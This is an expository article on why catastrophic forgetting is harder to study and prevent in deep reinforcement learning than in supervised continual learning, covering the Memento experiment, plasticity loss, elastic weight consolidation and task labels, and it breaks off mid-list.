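# Why catastrophic forgetting is harder in reinforcement learning than in standard continual learning

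## What is catastrophic forgetting, and why might reinforcement learning make it worse?

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of an artificial neural network to quickly and drastically lose what it has learned when it learns something new. A network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numerical weights. Training on new data adjusts those weights to fit that data, and nothing in the ordinary procedure preserves the values that worked for the old data. Researchers have known about the problem since the late 1980s. It matters most when a system has to keep learning for a long time, as is usually the case in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting rewards.

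Most research on forgetting has used supervised learning, where every training example comes with its correct answer. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) argued that reinforcement learning is the harder case, and that the difficulty appears even within a single video game.

### Standard continual learning

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time. "Incrementally" means that new learning should add to the old without overwriting it. Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on older ones. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that they do not. Simple networks that learned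 one set of data and then another forgot the first drastically, even after a little training on the second. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget far less in comparable circumstances.

The usual demonstration uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. A network learns to recognise the digits 0 to 4, then trains only on 5 to 9, and is then tested on all ten. When Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017) ran this with ordinary gradient descent in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Incremental Moment Matching*, average accuracy over the two halves was 47.72%. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) points out that a network can solve either half alone with about 99% accuracy, so a score near 50% is closer to excellent performance on one half and none on the other. *Deep Convolutional Spiking Neural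 Networks for Image Classification* (2019) tracked forgetting during training in a somewhat different type of network. After a single pass through the new digits, accuracy on them was already above 97%, while accuracy on the old ones had dropped to 10%, which is what guessing among ten digits would give.

Catastrophic forgetting comes from the order of the data, not from a lack of room in the network. As van de Ven and colleagues stress, the same network learns both old and new examples if it sees them mixed together.

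Researchers usually put a number on the loss by comparing two test scores. In the version that Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give, p(i, j) is the score on task j after training on tasks 1 to i, and the forgetting of task i over a sequence of N tasks is

F(i) = max(p(i, i) − p(N, i), 0).

A network that scored 0.99 on the first digits and 0.10 on them after learning the second set would have a forgetting of 0.89.

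In this setting, the experimenter provides the data as two separate datasets. The moment of the switch is known, so a method can save a copy of the old weights or add a new output layer then. The correct answers also don't change, so an image of a 3 has the same label before, during and after training on the later digits. Van de Ven and colleagues also describe "task-free" variants of continual learning, in which one task blends gradually into the next. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), which set out a widely used classification of these problems, assumes clear boundaries between tasks during training and says that without them the problem becomes less structured and "potentially a lot harder".

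### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward. Researchers formalise the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. In an Atari game, the actions are joystick and button inputs, the reward is the change in score, and the last few screen images commonly stand in for the state.

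A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

Nobody hands the agent the correct values. It could play each game to the end and add up the rewards, but these may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned them. The common alternative is temporal-difference (TD) learning, to which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, devote the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*. The agent takes one step, from s to the next state s', collects the reward r, and compares its old estimate with a slightly better informed one. The difference is the TD error:

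δ = r + γV(s') − V(s).

The agent then moves its estimate a small way towards the target, r + γV(s'), with a step size α:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.

Suppose an agent estimates V(s) as 5 and V(s') as 8, the reward is 1, and γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so the TD error is 8.2 − 5 = 3.2, and with α = 0.1 the new estimate of V(s) is 5 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 5.32. Revising a state's value from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is called a Bellman backup. Using another of the agent's own estimates, here V(s'), in the target is called bootstrapping.

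If the agent kept its values in a table, the update would change one entry and leave the others alone. A game with millions of possible screens needs a neural network instead, and the update becomes a change to the shared weights θ:

θ ← θ + αδ∇V(s),

where ∇V(s) is the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the value at s fastest. The same change also moves the values at other states. Sometimes that is welcome, since similar screens often deserve similar values, and sometimes it does damage.

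The deep Q-network (DQN) made this combination practical. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven Atari games from screen images alone. DQN estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, so its target is r + γ max Q(s', a'), with the maximum taken over the next actions a'. During training, the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks a random one to keep exploring.

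Two devices stabilise training. The first is a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) from which the algorithm draws random batches. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames. The second is a target network, an older copy of the value network that computes the targets and stays fixed for a while. Fedus and colleagues observe that the optimisation reduces to supervised learning during that interval, because the target for each transition stays the same. The algorithm must eventually refresh the copy, which changes the targets, because otherwise the network would never learn more than the old copy already contained.

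### Forgetting, interference and loss of plasticity

Many authors, including van de Ven and colleagues, use "catastrophic interference" and "catastrophic forgetting" to mean the same thing. "Interference" alone means the harm that an update on some data does to predictions elsewhere, which can be very small. Forgetting becomes catastrophic when interference is severe enough to destroy earlier learning. Milder interference also deserves attention. In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that their measure of interference correlates with unstable performance in DQN-style agents.

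Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting in that the network can no longer learn new things well, whether or not it remembers old ones. *AltNet* (2025) treats a network as having lost plasticity if a freshly initialised one can still improve more effectively. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long sequence of two-way image classification tasks and scored them only on the most recent task, so that forgetting could not affect the result. Accuracy reached 88% on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the networks did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

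In reinforcement learning, forgetting and loss of plasticity are easy to confuse. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk in an environment that never changed, using the widely used algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. On a graph of rewards, this might look like forgetting. They attribute it to lost plasticity, because most of the network's units had gone dormant and its internal representations had become much less diverse.

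The causes of forgetting and plasticity loss are also hard to separate. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports Elsayed and Mahmood's view that changing targets have more to do with forgetting than with plasticity loss, since in theory a network can follow a change of labels by adjusting only its output layer. The survey also cites contrary evidence that units go dormant even when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, where the targets shift but the inputs do not. A stalled or collapsing agent is therefore weak evidence of forgetting until someone has ruled out plasticity loss.

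### Why one game can behave like many tasks

The rules of an Atari game do not change while an agent plays it, so the MDP is fixed, and for years researchers counted each game as one task. But the network's training data change as the agent learns, because its actions affect what it sees next. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if the action with the highest estimated value is to move left, samples from the left-hand side will dominate the training data. If an update then makes moving right the highest-valued action, samples from the right-hand side will dominate instead. A digit classifier's predictions, by contrast, do not affect which image it sees next.

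Over a longer stretch of play, the shift resembles a sequence of tasks. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of connected rooms, a beginner sees almost only the first room, and later rooms enter the data only as the policy improves. *Clustering-Based Weight Orthogonalization for Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which a single task may contain several sub-policies that the agent has to learn one after another. Fedus and colleagues divided games into segments of play at the same score and noted that an agent cannot learn the segments independently, because it must pass through the earlier ones to reach the later ones. This differs from learning to classify digits, where a network can learn 5 to 9 without ever having seen a 2, because an agent that loses its skill in the first room can no longer reach the second.

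The training targets also change. In the worked example above, the target for state s was 8.2 because the estimate for the next state was 8. If later training revises that estimate to 2, the target for s falls to 2.8, even though the game and the reward haven't changed. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) lists the evolving policy and the changing target as separate sources of non-stationarity in reinforcement learning. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) adds that consecutive observations tend to be similar, so the network trains on long runs of similar data. It presents all three effects as conventional wisdom about why interference is so troublesome even in single-task reinforcement learning, but notes that these hypotheses were hard to test without a clear definition and measure of interference.

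Dividing a single game into "tasks" by score is as defensible as dividing MNIST by digit. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that no stream of data comes with tasks built in, so the researcher always draws the boundaries. They trained one network to imitate another whose weights changed gradually, and found that cutting the same stream into finer pieces, with the same total computation, changed which stretches the learner retained. These experiments were supervised, but the point also applies to reinforcement learning. The amount of forgetting a study reports will depend partly on where the researchers draw the boundaries between tasks.

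Fedus and colleagues studied forgetting in an agent that has not yet met a second task. This is a narrower subject than continual reinforcement learning as the field usually defines it. Pan and colleagues explain that in continual reinforcement learning, an agent meets a series of distinct tasks, and each new one threatens the skills it learned before. Forgetting is well documented in that setting. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found it in all three types of agent tested.

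### The argument of Fedus and colleagues

Their case for why reinforcement learning is harder than standard continual learning has three parts.

The sub-tasks in a game are unlabeled, so an agent receives no signal when it enters a new segment. In the digits experiment, the researcher knows when the second dataset begins and can give the learner that information. Fedus and colleagues used the score as a substitute for labels in their analysis, but acknowledged that other ways of dividing the game might be more revealing.

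The sub-tasks also belong to one MDP, so the value of the last state in one room depends on the value of the first state in the next. A Bellman backup therefore carries any error in the second value into the first. In digit classification, by contrast, misclassifying a 7 doesn't change the correct label for a 2.

The standard remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples with new ones, which allows a classifier to learn both halves of MNIST. The agents that Fedus and colleagues studied still showed interference, even though they all had a replay buffer, which seems to apply the same remedy. They "posit" that the reason is "complicated feedback effects of data generation and learning", meaning that what the network learns changes how the agent behaves, which changes what enters the buffer.

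This explanation of the results appears in one paragraph of the paper's discussion section. The experiments address a related question, whether interference occurs within a game at all. In the main experiment, a second agent started where the first had stalled, and in most games it got further. This is good evidence of interference, but the experiment did not include a supervised learner for comparison. It also cannot show how much missing labels, shared values and inadequate replay each contribute, so each needs separate evidence. Finer measurements tracked how training on one segment of a game changes the errors in others, with the target network deliberately held fixed. This removed the moving targets and made the conditions close to supervised learning, so these measurements cannot show how much the Bellman backups add to the interference.

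## Does learning one part of a game damage what was learned about another?

Fedus and colleagues tested whether interference holds an agent back within a single game by splitting one agent into two. If learning about a later part of a game damages what the network knows about an earlier part, a separate network that only has to learn the later part should get further. They called this the Memento experiment, after a film whose hero has amnesia and must act without remembering how he got there.

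### The Memento experiment

Fedus and colleagues trained an agent until its score stopped improving. They then copied its value network into a new agent, which started every episode at the position where the old one had stalled. The two agents shared no weights after the copy, so nothing the new agent learned could damage the old agent's play. The new agent trained only on what happened after that position, so it was free to forget the earlier part of the game.

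The first test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare. The agent, Rainbow-CTS, adds an internally generated reward for exploration to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. It quickly reached a score of 6,600 but made no further progress, even though training continued to 200 million frames. New agents that started from that point in the game reliably scored more, up to 14,500.

Fedus and colleagues conclude that the first agent could not learn from experience beyond the plateau without degrading the play that had brought it that far. They reject the explanation that it had never discovered what lay beyond, because its replay buffer already contained experience from there. New agents also got further in *Gravitar* and *Venture*, two other games that are hard to explore. The text lists *Private Eye* as a third, but a figure caption gives a slightly lower score there, which Fedus and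 colleagues attribute to the game's countdown timer.

The team then repeated the experiment across the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games, using Rainbow without the exploration reward. To choose a starting position automatically, they took a recorded episode from the trained agent's replay buffer and found when the score first reached its maximum. The new agent beat the original in 75% of games, with a median improvement of 25%. With plain DQN, the figures were 73.8% and 17%. The games that improved included *Breakout* and *Asterix*, which have no sequence of distinct rooms.

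In games where the new agent failed to improve, Fedus and colleagues mostly blame a bad starting position, such as one from which no player could escape. When they used varied starting positions instead, the agent improved in a larger share of games, but the median improvement fell to 11.9%. They say the median fell because it is harder to learn to play well from many positions at once.

The second agent also adds training time and a second set of weights, either of which might explain the gain. Training the original Rainbow agent for 400 million frames, twice the usual length, raised the median score by only 3.3%. Doubling the network's capacity raised it by 7.4% according to the paper's text, but not at all according to a figure caption. These results are all well below the second agent's 25% gain. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, neither longer training nor a network as large as two agents combined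 reliably took Rainbow-CTS past its plateau.

### Does the copy just have an easier problem?

Even with these controls, the copy keeps its most obvious advantage of skipping the first part of the game. The original agent must reach the plateau before it can practise beyond it, and a single random exploratory move on the way may end the attempt. The copy practises there from the first frame of every episode. It also has to estimate values for fewer kinds of situation.

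Longer training adds little experience beyond the plateau. Suppose the original agent spends 1% of its frames there. Extending its training from 200 million to 400 million frames raises that experience from 2 million frames to 4 million. The copy gets as much in its first 4 million frames. Fedus and colleagues report that the copy needed only 5 million frames to match the median gain that the original made in an extra 200 million, and present this as a sign of the copy's greater efficiency. But with these invented figures, one would expect a large difference in speed even without interference.

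They also point out the similarity to Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to the edge of what an agent has explored and explores further from there using a basic strategy. Go-Explore makes progress in hard games, so a better starting position can help by itself.

The abstract of *MEMENTO*, an earlier workshop version of the work, describes an experiment that addresses this objection better. A single agent divided *Montezuma's Revenge* into segments by score and learned a separate value function for each. It learned better than the ordinary agent. Because it was one agent trained end to end, a convenient starting position is unlikely to explain the improvement. The researchers then distilled the separate value functions into one network of the original size by training it to reproduce what they had learned. The original network therefore had room for the better solution, but ordinary training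 had failed to find it.

This makes a shortage of capacity an unlikely cause, but interference may not be the only one left. Giving each segment its own value function also gives each segment a network that has not yet trained on anything else. If the original network had become hard to train, using new ones would have fixed that too.

### How training on one segment changes the errors in others

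Fedus and colleagues also looked for interference more directly. They trained a Rainbow agent on transitions from one equal-score segment of a game and measured how the TD errors changed in all the segments. The results form a matrix in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the relative change in the error on segment *j* after training on segment *i*. Diagonal entries show whether the agent learned the segment it trained on. In the other entries, a fall in error means that this learning generalised to another segment, and a rise means that it interfered.

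The experiment compared two games in which the Memento agent had made no significant progress, *Pong* and *Qbert*, with two in which it had, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Breakout*. In *Pong*, training on almost any segment reduced the errors in the others. *Qbert* was similar, except that training on later segments consistently raised the error at the start of the game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the experiment covered the first five segments, which include milestones such as collecting the first key and leaving the first room. Training on any of these segments reduced the error in that segment and raised it in the other four.

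The changes in *Breakout* were less regular, but training on later segments damaged earlier ones more than training on earlier segments damaged later ones. The Memento explanation requires this asymmetry, since an agent that learns about new territory must still be able to play through the earlier segments to reach it.

The target network stayed fixed during these measurements, so the matrices show interference through shared weights, not the spread of errors by Bellman backups. Suppose the target for a state in the first room is 10 and the agent's estimate is 9, so the TD error is 1. If training on the second room lowers that estimate to 6, the error grows to 4. The target is still 10, so the whole change comes from the weights that the two rooms share.

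A larger TD error also does not always mean worse play. If every value estimate in a room falls by the same amount, the errors change but the highest-valued action stays the same. The fixed targets are themselves estimates, so moving away from them does not necessarily make the values less accurate. The matrices are most convincing alongside the Memento results, because interference appeared in the two games where a separate agent had helped. That match is only suggestive, though, because it rests on four games.

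### Loss of plasticity as a rival explanation

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) proposes loss of plasticity as an alternative explanation for several results in deep reinforcement learning, and one of the Memento controls suggests it may matter here too.

Fedus and colleagues ran the experiment both with the original agent's weights and with new random ones. Rainbow copies did better with the original weights, as expected if earlier learning was useful later. DQN copies did better with random weights, which fits the definition of lost plasticity in *AltNet*, where a network is compared with a fresh one. But Fedus and colleagues stress that the difference was small for both agents, and suggest only that what an agent learns early in a game may be of limited use later.

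In *Montezuma's Revenge*, copies with random weights and copies with the original weights both quickly passed the plateau at 6,600. If the original weights had become impossible to train, the copies that kept them would have stalled as the original agent did. This is good evidence that lost plasticity was not the whole problem. It isn't conclusive, because a partly damaged network might still be able to learn the copy's easier task.

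Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether game-playing networks become harder to train. They saved an agent's network at intervals, trained each saved version on the same kind of new problem, reproducing the outputs of a randomly initialised network, and measured the error left after a fixed amount of training. In most games, versions saved later in the agent's training did "modestly worse" on average.

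They found a stronger effect where rewards are sparse. The last hidden layer of a network turns each state into a list of numbers, called its features. The "feature rank" measures roughly how many independent directions they span. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the rank declined over training, and in some agents the features collapsed almost completely. An agent that has never received a reward can predict its future rewards perfectly by outputting zero everywhere, and one way to do so is to shrink all the features towards zero. When a reward does arrive, the network can hardly distinguish the states that led to it from any others.

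Lyle and colleagues countered this with a method called InFeR. It adds several extra outputs g₁, g₂, … to the network and penalises them for drifting from a scaled-up version of their initial values:

penalty = Σᵢ (gᵢ(x; θ) − βgᵢ(x; θ₀))²,

where x is a state, θ₀ are the initial weights, θ the current ones, and β a fixed scale. The network must therefore keep features that can still produce these outputs. InFeR greatly improved Rainbow's score in *Montezuma's Revenge* without any special exploration method. Double DQN, a variant of DQN that otherwise earned nothing in this game, overtook ordinary Rainbow in the last 40 million frames.

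This is strong evidence that poor features, and not only poor exploration, can stop an agent from getting started. It is less relevant to the plateau at 6,600, because Rainbow-CTS had already learned a good deal of the game by then and its exploration reward gave it something other than zero to predict. Lyle and colleagues found that agents with more to predict had a higher feature rank, so Rainbow-CTS was probably less prone to this kind of collapse.

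Reduced interference could also explain InFeR's success. When Lyle and colleagues gave the agent a set of fixed random features, its performance did not improve, so they concluded that InFeR works by changing how the whole network learns. By slowing the drift of the network's features, InFeR may protect old predictions from new updates.

**Plasticity injection.** A cleaner test comes from Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*. The Memento experiment changes the starting position, the training data and sometimes the weights, whereas this intervention aims to change only the network's ability to learn. Partway through training, the researchers freeze the last layers of the network, h(x; θ), and add two identical copies of a freshly initialised replacement. The new prediction is

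h(x; θ) + h(x; θ₁) − h(x; θ₂).

At first, θ₁ and θ₂ are equal, so the two new terms cancel and the agent behaves as before. Training then changes θ₁ while θ and θ₂ stay fixed. The earlier layers continue to learn, and the number of trainable weights stays the same. If the agent now improves after a plateau, it is probably because its old layers had become hard to train.

Nikishin and colleagues tested plasticity injection on Double DQN in 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. Judging the learning curves by eye, they counted a consistent improvement in 12 games, a minor one in 18, a negligible effect in 24 and a negative one in 3. In *Phoenix*, the agent had stopped improving completely, and the injection doubled its final score. Plasticity is hard to measure directly, so they describe its loss as their "best interpretation" of such gains.

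Their study also includes a plateau that looks like neither forgetting nor lost plasticity. In *Assault*, the agent stalled at about 2,800 points, and injection didn't help. The researchers found that enemies begin to arrive from the sides at around that score. Until then, the agent had only needed to shoot upwards, and it had learned to ignore the two actions it now needed. They attribute the plateau to poor exploration.

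Comparing these results with those of Fedus and colleagues for the same four games gives the following picture:

| Game | Memento agent | Effect of training on one segment | Plasticity injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | no significant gain | errors elsewhere mostly fall | negligible |
| *Qbert* | no significant gain | errors elsewhere mostly fall, except at the start of the game | negligible |
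| *Breakout* | gain | errors elsewhere often rise | consistent gain |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | gain | errors elsewhere rise | negligible |

In three of the four games, signs of interference and plasticity loss are either both present or both absent. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) also found that plasticity loss was not a significant issue in *Pong* or *Qbert*, even when the agent made many weight updates per step of play. A Memento agent's gain in a game like *Breakout* could therefore come from avoiding interference, avoiding plasticity loss, or both.

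The apparent exception, *Montezuma's Revenge*, is an unfair comparison because Nikishin and colleagues used an agent without an exploration reward, and fresh layers cannot help an agent that finds almost nothing to learn from. Injecting plasticity into Rainbow-CTS at 6,600 points, while still making it play from the beginning, would be a much better test.

The agents in the Memento experiment can lose plasticity under other conditions. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that both Rainbow and DQN did so when they cycled through ten Atari games. It found no such loss when the agent cycled through ten modes of *Freeway* or ten modes of *Space Invaders*. Segments of one game are probably more like modes of a game than separate games, so this weakly favours interference over plasticity loss. However, *Space Invaders* is one of the games in which Nikishin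 and colleagues found a consistent gain from plasticity injection, which appeared after about 100 million frames.

### Can both explanations be right?

Interference and loss of plasticity may also be two effects of the same condition. How far an update at state u moves the value at state v depends on the gradient kernel, K(v, u) = ∇V(v)·∇V(u), which is the inner product of the value gradients at the two states. The update leaves the value at v unchanged if the kernel is zero, but moves it if the kernel is large, whether or not that value needed to change.

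In the extreme case, the gradients at all states point in the same direction. Every update then moves all the values together, which is severe interference. The network can also no longer learn to distinguish good states from bad ones, because it cannot raise one state's value without raising the others.

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) connects interference to plasticity in its review of methods for preserving plasticity. One of these methods reduces churn, the unintended change in values or chosen actions at states outside the training batch. The paper describes it as suppressing the kernel entries that link different states. A method that reduces interference can therefore also preserve plasticity, so its success would not show whether interference or loss of plasticity had been limiting the agent.

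*Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for this research, also describes accurate measurement of plasticity as an open question. According to *AltNet*, none of the proposed warning signs explains plasticity loss consistently across settings, so the paper uses performance as a stand-in. This is reasonable for comparing remedies, but it makes lost plasticity hard to distinguish from any other problem that fresh weights would solve.

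A third possible reason for an agent to stall without forgetting is that its value estimates grow out of control. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots while adding random noise to their observations or actions. Reinitialising the networks at regular intervals helped on the two harder tasks, and plasticity loss was strongest early in training. In the most difficult noisy conditions, however, the growth in value estimates was the main reason for failure. These agents and tasks were very different from Rainbow playing Atari, so the finding doesn't explain the Memento results.

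In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) study plasticity in a changing environment. Their method moves a network's least useful units part of the way back towards their initial weights. It was the only method tested that avoided a collapse in all 15 runs with a simulated ant walking on ground of changing slipperiness. Because the environment itself changes, the result provides little evidence about segments of one fixed game.

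### A skill lost inside *Montezuma's Revenge*

It is hard to establish why an agent's performance plateaus, but testing whether learning one part of a game damages what it learned about another doesn't require a plateau. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, trained an agent to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from Room 7 onwards. They then trained it on the whole game from the first room, testing throughout how well it could still play Room 7.

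The agent's success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. After about 20 million steps, the agent began reaching Room 7 in normal play and its success rate there started to recover, but it did not return to its original level. The researchers repeated the training with two methods for preserving old skills. Behavioural cloning penalises the agent for departing from its old policy on a stored set of states from the later rooms. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old policy. Success in Room 7 stayed stable with either method. With behavioural cloning, the agent also learned the full game faster and reached a higher score.

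This is the clearest evidence that learning one part of a game can destroy a skill learned in another. Loss of plasticity would make it hard for the agent to learn the early rooms, but wouldn't by itself erase its ability to play a later one. Neither remedy gives the network fresh weights, either.

The experiment differs from the one by Fedus and colleagues in two ways. The agent learned the later rooms first, so training on early rooms damaged what it had learned about later ones, whereas the Memento explanation requires damage in the opposite direction. The agent also used PPO, which has no replay buffer, so the result does not show whether replay would have protected what it had learned about Room 7.

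Both remedies relied on knowing which rooms the old policy had mastered and when the new training began. The researchers had this information, so they could store the right states and save the right weights beforehand, but an agent learning a game from scratch does not have it. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that in some environments it may be hard to identify the states in which the agent's behaviour should be preserved.

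## What is lost when nothing marks where one task ends and another begins?

Most methods against forgetting, including the two that preserved the agent's skill in Room 7, need information about what to protect and when. They usually get it from a task label, an external signal that identifies which task the current data belong to.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of information that task signals provide. Knowing which task it faces can help an agent choose how to behave, and knowing where one task ends and another begins can help it decide when to consolidate what it knows. An agent learning a single game receives neither kind of information.

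### What task labels do in standard methods

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, depends mainly on the boundary. Suppose a network has learned task A, ending with weights θ*, and now trains on task B. The method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for task B:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

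Here λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one, and Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on weight i. *Continual Learning* (2020) gives the usual formula, which is the diagonal of a quantity called the Fisher information matrix:

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(ŷ)/∂θᵢ)²],

where ŷ is an output drawn from the network's own predictions on task A's data. Fᵢ is large if a small change to the weight would alter those predictions a lot. With λ = 1, moving a weight with F = 4 by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the loss, while the same move for a weight with F = 0.01 adds about 0.001. The network therefore learns task B mostly by changing the weights that task A needs least.

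Kirkpatrick and colleagues recorded θ* and F at each switch between tasks. They trained a DQN-style agent on ten Atari games in turn, returning to some games several times, and began to protect a game only after the agent had played it for 20 million frames. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. The agent's total score across the ten games stayed below 1 without the penalty. Adding the penalty let it learn to play several games, though not as well as ten separate agents would have.

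Within one game, it is unclear when to take the snapshots. An agent that has learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* does so in every episode, so taking a snapshot at each room change would produce thousands, many from a network that cannot yet play the second room. The penalties would also accumulate, and Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018) warn in *Task-Free Continual Learning* that adding up importance weights at frequent updates would make them so large that the gradients explode. The derivation of the penalty also assumes that the data for the two tasks are independent, but in a game the correct values in one room depend on the next room, so a snapshot may preserve an error.

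A network with a separate final layer, or head, for each task shares its early layers across tasks but needs the task's identity to select the right head. In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) combined such heads with elastic weight consolidation in an agent called OWL and trained it on five small mazes in turn. At each change of maze, OWL switched heads and emptied its replay buffer. When tested without the maze's identity, OWL tried different heads and favoured those with the smallest TD error. Its median score was 0.59, compared with 0.85 when it received the identity. OWL still needed the task boundaries during training, and Kessler and colleagues leave detecting them to future work.

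*Breakout* has no obvious place to switch heads because the player removes the wall brick by brick. Nearly identical screens on either side of any boundary will train different heads, so each head has to learn much the same thing from less data.

Other methods freeze the weights that an old task uses and give the new task different ones. Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, note that this can prevent forgetting entirely. *TSN-Affinity* (2026) uses a related approach to learn five Atari games from recorded play. Each game has its own mask, which selects part of the network, and the agent is still told at test time which game it is playing so that it can choose the right mask. Freezing is safe only once a task is finished, but a game's first room is never finished, because the agent returns to it in every episode and may still have much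 to learn there. Freezing the weights for that room early would stop the agent from improving there.

Labels also help to balance replay. Caccia and colleagues kept one buffer for the current task and another for all earlier ones, so they could reserve at least 20% of training for the current task. They acknowledge that this requires knowing when the task changes, and suggest sampling recent data more often instead. But in a game, recent data are not the same as data from a new segment, because the last few thousand frames may include every room the agent can reach.

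Researchers need labels to measure forgetting, because they have to score each task separately. Kirkpatrick and colleagues could test their agent on all ten games at regular intervals. An ordinary game score does not show which segment of a game an agent has forgotten. An agent that can no longer leave the first room scores nothing in the later ones, even if it could still play them perfectly. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore tested their agent by placing it directly in Room 7.

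### A visible label does not prevent forgetting

An agent can fail to keep its tasks apart even when it can see which one it is in. Liu and colleagues showed this with a simple environment called Two-Room, which has two unconnected rooms, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares. In room one, the agent starts at the top left and should reach the bottom right as fast as possible, while in room two it should do the opposite. The agent's input includes its position and the room number, so it can always tell the rooms apart.

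The researchers train the agent in room one for the first third of training and in room two for the rest, and they keep testing how well it would do in room one. A DQN agent's performance in room one collapses. A simpler agent that uses tile coding, a fixed way of describing the input in which the two rooms share no features, keeps its performance in room one while it learns room two.

A small invented model shows how a network can forget despite seeing the label. Let x be the agent's progress from the top left (0) to the bottom right (1), and let z be 0 in room one and 1 in room two. Suppose the value estimate is

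V = wx + bz + cxz,

and the correct values are 10x in room one and 10 − 10x in room two. The weights w = 10, b = 10, c = −20 are correct in both rooms. If all three weights start at zero, training in room one produces w = 10, b = 0, c = 0. In room two, z is always 1, so w and c have the same effect on the estimate and gradient descent changes them by equal amounts. Training there ends with w = 0, b = 10, c = −10. These weights are exactly right for room two, but they give every position in room one a value of 0.

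The model has enough capacity for both rooms, and its input includes the room number. It forgets room one because many weight settings fit room two, and nothing in the training favours one that also fits room one.

The digits experiment has the same feature, since an image of a 7 can only belong to the second half of training. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, too, the screen layout usually identifies the room. Labels protect old learning when the training procedure uses them, for example to save a copy of the weights or switch to another head. Segments of a game are unlabeled, as Fedus and colleagues point out, but just adding the segment's number to the agent's input would probably not help much.

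The rooms in the Two-Room experiment are unconnected, so no state in room one has a next state in room two. Errors in room two's values therefore cannot reach room one through a Bellman backup. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to DQN's neural network, which uses the same weights for both rooms.

### Supervised learning can also lack labels

A game has no task labels, unlike the usual supervised experiments, but task-free variants of supervised learning lack them too. *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) compares 11 methods for classification tasks with clear boundaries. Those boundaries come from the choice of benchmark, and they are also common in reinforcement learning research, where Pan and colleagues observe that most continual methods assume known tasks and clear boundaries.

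Aljundi and colleagues replaced the missing boundaries with a rule based on the network's loss. Their method is similar to elastic weight consolidation, but measures a weight's importance by how sensitive the network's output is to it. The rule works as follows:

1. Track the mean and variance of the last few losses. When both fall below set thresholds, assume that the network has learned the current material and update the importance weights.
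2. Do not update them again until the mean loss has risen clearly above its level at that plateau, which suggests that harder or unfamiliar data have arrived.
3. Average each new set of importance weights with the earlier ones, so that the penalty does not keep growing.

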